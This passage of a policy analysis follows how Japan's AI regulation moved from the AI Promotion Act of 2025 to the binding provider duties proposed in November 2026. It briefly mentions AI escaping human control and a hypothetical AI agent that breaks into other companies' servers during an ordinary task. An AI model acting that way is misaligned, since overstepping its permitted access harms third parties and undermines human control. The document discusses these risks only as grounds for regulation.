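The differences from the 2024 draft law are considerable:

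| | 2024 draft law | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of foundation models above a certain scale and for certain purposes, both still undecided | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI, with separate responsibilities for government, research bodies and citizens |
| Duties | Seven measures on safety, security and disclosure | Try to make active use of AI, and cooperate with government measures |
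| Reporting | Regular reports to the government or a third party, and further information on demand | No regular reports; the government may ask for information |
| Sanctions | Fines and possibly criminal punishment | None; the government may give guidance and advice, and perhaps publish a company's name |

The Act covers far more companies than the draft law but requires much less of them. The study group had also recommended considering rules that expressly cover foreign companies, but the January draft contains no such article. Article 7 does not distinguish by nationality, so it may well cover foreign companies, but the government has no special means of making them respond.

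### Explanations for the change

The size of the change depends on the starting point. Habuka describes a "marked departure" from the proposals of early 2024. Habuka also counts the Cabinet Office's May 2024 paper among those recommending new regulation of large models, though that paper had only suggested considering it. Fukuoka compares the bill with Japan's earlier reliance on voluntary guidelines and finds a slight adjustment. Still, the binding duties in the draft law had disappeared within a year.

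Business pressure is an obvious explanation for the Interim Report's preference for existing law and voluntary effort, which matches what most of the companies at the September 2024 hearings had asked for. Officials had outlined a promotion bill by November, before Keidanren's representative presented its survey to the study group and before the public consultation. Those submissions therefore came too late to decide the basic design, unless officials had seen the survey results earlier. The hearings or private conversations could have influenced it. The duty to cooperate is harder to explain as a concession to business, because officials chose stronger wording than the health law's.

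Habuka also points to the change of policy in the United States. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting duty. By then the Japanese government had already published its draft report and outlined its bill, so the revocation cannot have caused Japan's change of policy. But Trump had promised it during his campaign, and his election in November may have influenced Japanese officials. The revocation also removed one of the foreign examples that the 2024 draft had relied on, which would have made it harder to restore binding duties before the cabinet approved the bill.

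The LDP had also lost its lower house majority in October 2024, and Habuka argues that the divided Diet made ambitious legislation difficult. The first known outline of the promotion bill dates from the following month, which fits this argument. It is less clear that the opposition would have resisted stricter duties.

Doubts about size thresholds do not explain why reporting duties and penalties disappeared altogether. The study group noted that some recent models performed well without being large, and left open what else a rule might take into account. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention in Japan with a small, cheap and capable model, but Habuka observes that this had little effect on the report, which had already moved away from regulating only large models. The 2024 draft had no fixed threshold, so the government could have addressed doubts about size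 by designating developers by what their models could do or how people used them.

The LDP's own aims favored a promotion law but did not require the government to drop rules for extremely risky models. Masaki Taira, now digital minister, repeated the White Paper's "AI-friendly" goal in his written statement to the December meeting, and Ishiba spoke of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and introduce AI. But the White Paper had also wanted minimal rules for extremely risky models.

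Officials most likely chose a promotion law in the autumn of 2024, soon after hearing industry's objections and after the government had lost its majority. Events in Washington then probably reinforced the decision. The November paper supports this timing but does not show who persuaded whom.

### Was the Act too weak?

Critics objected first to the lack of compulsion. Nakayama accepts that this may help Japanese companies compete, but he argues that vague duties can also discourage innovation, because companies cannot tell where the legal limits are or what precautions to take. He adds that the Act does not settle who is liable when an AI product injures someone, and that divisions between ministries could make it harder to apply.

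Fukuoka rejected the charge that a law without penalties must be ineffective. Like ABEJA and Preferred Networks at the hearings, he preferred to rely on the laws for each field, because a single set of penalties would be a poor fit for AI's many uses. He conceded that some of these laws had yet to catch up with AI. Ministries can also work out liability for a particular product more precisely than a general law could, which partly answers Nakayama's second point. But until they do, companies and injured people have to rely on general rules such as product liability.

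At the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 2 June, a member defended the lack of severe penalties on different grounds. The member said that the authorities often hesitate to use such penalties where the law is unclear, so a framework without them might let officials and companies raise problems sooner. The member wanted the new Headquarters to take on problems that fell between several laws, as well as those usually left to people to settle through civil claims.

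That could work with companies that value good relations with the government, but it is less convincing for others. Habuka, who broadly supported the government's approach, warned that if information was collected voluntarily, companies that cooperated might face criticism for what they disclosed, while those that refused escaped attention. He suggested using the information to identify good practice and limiting who could see sensitive material.

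Fukuoka's argument is also weaker for frontier models than for medical devices or cars. No single ministry or statute covers a general-purpose model before someone builds it into a product. The final Interim Report still lists no existing law for the risk of AGI escaping human control.

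## Applying the Act and the return of binding duties, June 2025 to late 2026

The last chapters of the AI Promotion Act took effect on 1 September 2025. On 19 December the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guideline that Article 13 requires, and four days later the cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan. One Asia Lawyers warned companies not to treat the Act's lack of penalties as a reason to do nothing, because the new guideline and the older AI Guidelines for Business set out conduct that the Act does not specify.

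The plan mainly aimed to promote AI. In its outline, the Cabinet Office set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It grouped the measures under four policies: using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. Officials expected to revise the plan every year for the time being, but Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted a fuller version by the summer of 2026. According to a Cabinet Office discussion paper, she asked for investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy.

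The government released a draft of the second plan on 19 June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributed the early revision to rapid advances in AI. In the draft, the government highlighted cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, with a commitment to an "active and continual review" of AI rules, including the Act.

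In its comments on the draft AI Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the business association JANE objected to having less than a week to reply and asked for about a month. It argued that officials could not spread AI throughout society without working with industry, and could not learn industry's views in so short a time. JANE had made the same complaint about the consultation on the guideline. The consultation on the Interim Report had lasted four weeks. A few days is especially short for an association that must first agree a position with its members.

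### Keidanren's request and the LDP's new White Paper

On 9 January 2026 Keidanren presented its requests to a government working group on regulatory reform. It said that regulation must not obstruct innovation, and asked the government to allow AI tools that revise contracts. The obstacle is presumably the Attorney Act, which reserves most paid legal work for lawyers. Keidanren proposed safeguards, such as requiring companies to check the output or having lawyers supervise.

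Keidanren was therefore willing to accept a duty on companies if it would allow a use of AI that the law might otherwise prevent. The 2024 draft law, by contrast, would have placed new duties on developers without removing any existing restriction.

The government has taken up the issue but not settled it. Its regulatory reform plan of 21 July includes an item on AI under the Attorney Act, according to a column by TIMEWELL, a Japanese company. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that a Digital Agency panel began discussing on 24 November how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make. The panel planned to agree on a basic approach by the end of the year. On 27 November the government's main regulatory reform council put AI in the licensed professions on its agenda, with recommendations due around May 2027,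 according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026).

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, a set of proposals published on 19 May 2026, calls for three changes in thinking, the last of which is "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'". The party's 2024 White Paper had already linked trust to AI policy by treating safety as a condition of growth. The slogan leaves open whether rules should be binding, because a government could try to build trust with either compulsory reports or a voluntary guideline.

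Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, used similar language in October when he opened the government's review of the Act. He said that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough to deal with the situation. Within a month, the review had produced a plan for binding duties.

### Why the government reopened the Act

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara ordered the review on 22 October 2026, at the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), he told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister in charge of AI strategy, to review the Act and related laws and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. The council's main business was still promoting AI. The council was also inviting companies to report rules that hindered AI, as 日本時事新聞 noted.

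The Cabinet Office gave the review to a working group under its expert panel on AI strategy. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes the group's first two meetings. The group's founding paper cites growing concern that high-performance AI could put lives in serious danger, either because people misuse it or because it behaves unexpectedly. The legal basis for the review is the Act's review clause, which the government had begun to use less than fourteen months after the Act came fully into force.

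George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, three of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft law, are members, as is Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo. The two members from business are Miho Naganuma, for Keidanren, and Yosuke Okada, chief executive of ABEJA, whose lawyer had opposed rules aimed at large models in 2024. Business therefore has a slightly smaller share of the seats than on the earlier study group, where companies and industry bodies held five of fourteen. The draft law's writers hold three of the seven seats, compared with two of the fourteen before.

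At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed where the Act had fallen short. The minutes again omit speakers' names. One comment was that Article 16, under which the state gathers information and gives advice, worked in some cases but not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another was that Article 16 deals with cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, but the government might need reports when harm is only a risk. There was also a gap before release, because the laws for each industry apply close to the point of use, not while a company is building or testing a model.

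Officials added a more specific reason in their outline of 18 November: some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞 points out that the outline does not name the companies or the inquiries, so readers cannot judge from it how much the refusals mattered. They are still the firmest evidence for changing the law. In 2024 Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks had asked whether anything had happened in Japan that would justify legislation. The refusals had already happened, while most of the reasons in the outline concern what might happen. Critics of a law without penalties would have expected this weakness.

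Officials could now cite laws in California and other states in place of the revoked American reporting duty. Their comparison lists a maximum civil penalty of $1 million under those state laws, and an EU maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for general-purpose models.

### The drafts of 11 and 18 November

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials saw a strong need for hard law only where an AI system above a certain level of performance posed one of certain specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases.

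They proposed a duty on companies to make such systems safe, reports to the state, and powers to recommend improvements and to issue orders backed by penalties. The group would deal first with companies that provide AI as a service, because no industry law covered them. Officials thought criminal law and industry laws could already deal with much of what users did.

The outline of 18 November, which members considered by circulation rather than at a meeting, added detail to the scheme. It covers the risks of AI being misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and of AI behaving unexpectedly in ways that seriously disrupt society. In February 2025 the study group had left AI's use in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction to the relevant ministries. Including unexpected behaviour partly fills the gap on loss of control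 that JEITA had pointed out.

Officials still thought it wrong to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the basic policy of promotion. They chose what they called indirect penalties, under which a company would be punished only for failing to respond when the state intervened, not for neglecting safety itself. Officials were not entirely consistent about which failures would be punished. Their explanation covers companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report, while their list of the law's contents mentions only breaches of the reporting duty and of orders.

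This design answers the study group's objection that penalties require precise definitions. An order can specify exactly what one company must do, so the statute can be more general. The drawback is delay, because a careless company risks no penalty until officials notice the problem and act. At the first meeting, members had also discussed emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety was at stake, but officials did not include immediate penalties in the outline.

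The law would cover a foreign service if people in Japan used it to a certain extent. A company that only builds another company's AI into its own product would probably have lighter duties, since officials thought it reasonable for the original provider to make the AI safe. Lighter duties would suit Keidanren, whose members are mostly providers and users.

Officials put off setting the performance threshold. They had shown the group the European and American thresholds, which were still based on the computing used in training. One member expected the computing needed for a given level of ability to fall, and wanted to measure what models can do as well. Others worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them. The group also noted that nobody may know who developed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and that a duty on service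 providers would then be difficult to enforce.

### From outline to bill

The group met again on 27 November, and the government presented the outline of a bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press story, reports that the bill would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wanted to complete the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gave no date.

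*日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, gives more detail on the safety duty. Companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and stop it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. The government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and penalise only a company that still refused.

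Suppose an AI agent with many Japanese users breaks into a company's server while carrying out an ordinary task. If the harm is serious, the provider must report the incident. The government can ask for more information, such as how the provider tested the agent, and refusing to answer can lead to a penalty. If officials find the safeguards too weak, they recommend changes, then order them if the provider does nothing. Under the present Act, they could only ask for the information and give advice.

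The new duties would not normally cover a chatbot that gives users' personal details to strangers, because a privacy breach is not one of the specified risks.

### What business has said about the review

Six companies gave their views on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

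Anthropic went furthest in favour of regulation. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding duties it suggested included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted each evaluation or report to count in several countries, and reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal duty in Japan.

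Anthropic's position weakens Fujimura's argument that foreign developers would not comply, at least for one large developer. However, a company that supports a law might still not obey an unwelcome order.

Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It wanted incident reports to fit with existing cybersecurity reporting and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted the same safety standards for every company, regardless of its size or nationality and whether or not its models were open-weight.

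SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, asked officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. Its main concern was that rules that failed to reach foreign providers would put the burden on Japanese ones, which SoftBank had also argued in the 2025 consultation.

The outline a week later included several of these points. Officials promised to keep Japan's rules in line with foreign ones, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate paperwork and cover foreign services. They did not fully accept Google's narrow view of reporting, because they wanted to be able to collect information when serious harm was likely, not only after it had occurred. SB Intuitions' concern remains partly unanswered, because the outline covers foreign companies but does not explain how Japan would enforce an order against one with no staff or assets in the country.

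日本時事新聞's reports on the two drafts include no statement from Keidanren. The federation can speak in the group through Naganuma, but the minutes omit speakers' names, so her comments cannot be identified. Several comments at the first meeting, including the warning against using AI law for every risk, fit Keidanren's earlier positions, but other members could equally have made them.

### Comparison with the 2024 draft law

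| | 2024 draft law | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose | Providers of high-performance AI services with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Risks | No fixed list | Cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction or explosives, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption |
| Safety duties | Seven measures, with details written by companies or industry associations | A general duty to take safety measures, with details undecided |
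| Reports | Regular, and on demand | After serious harm, and on demand |
| State powers | Published assessments, requests for correction, orders and inspections | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | Fines and possibly criminal punishment for breaches of reporting duties and orders, and perhaps of the seven measures | For failing to report or obey; type and amount undecided |
| Foreign companies | A main target, but exact reach undecided | Covered if use in Japan is high enough |
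| AI Safety Institute | Could receive developers' reports | Larger role, details undecided |

The two schemes are most similar in enforcement. Under the narrower reading of the 2024 draft, as under the other scheme, a developer with weak safeguards would have faced a penalty only after defying an order.

They differ more in what the government would know before anything went wrong. The new duty to report serious harm should help Japan hear about incidents sooner, but the government would learn little from it about the training or security of a model that had not yet caused harm. Without regular reports, officials would have to know enough about such a model to ask the right questions. On this point, Anthropic's six-monthly reports would come closer to the 2024 draft than the government's plan does.

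The new scheme also gives business a less definite role. The five items that the November outline would put into law omit the industry codes of the 2024 draft, though officials writing the bill could still leave the details to industry. The five items also omit telling users when generative AI is in use, publishing a model's limits, and supporting research on social risks, which were all among the seven measures.

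By early December the government had not published the bill. According to a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng, Kyodo had reported on 11 November that an overall plan for reform was due by the end of the year. Kihara wanted ministers to work out the details of "strengthening AI governance" soon after the new year.
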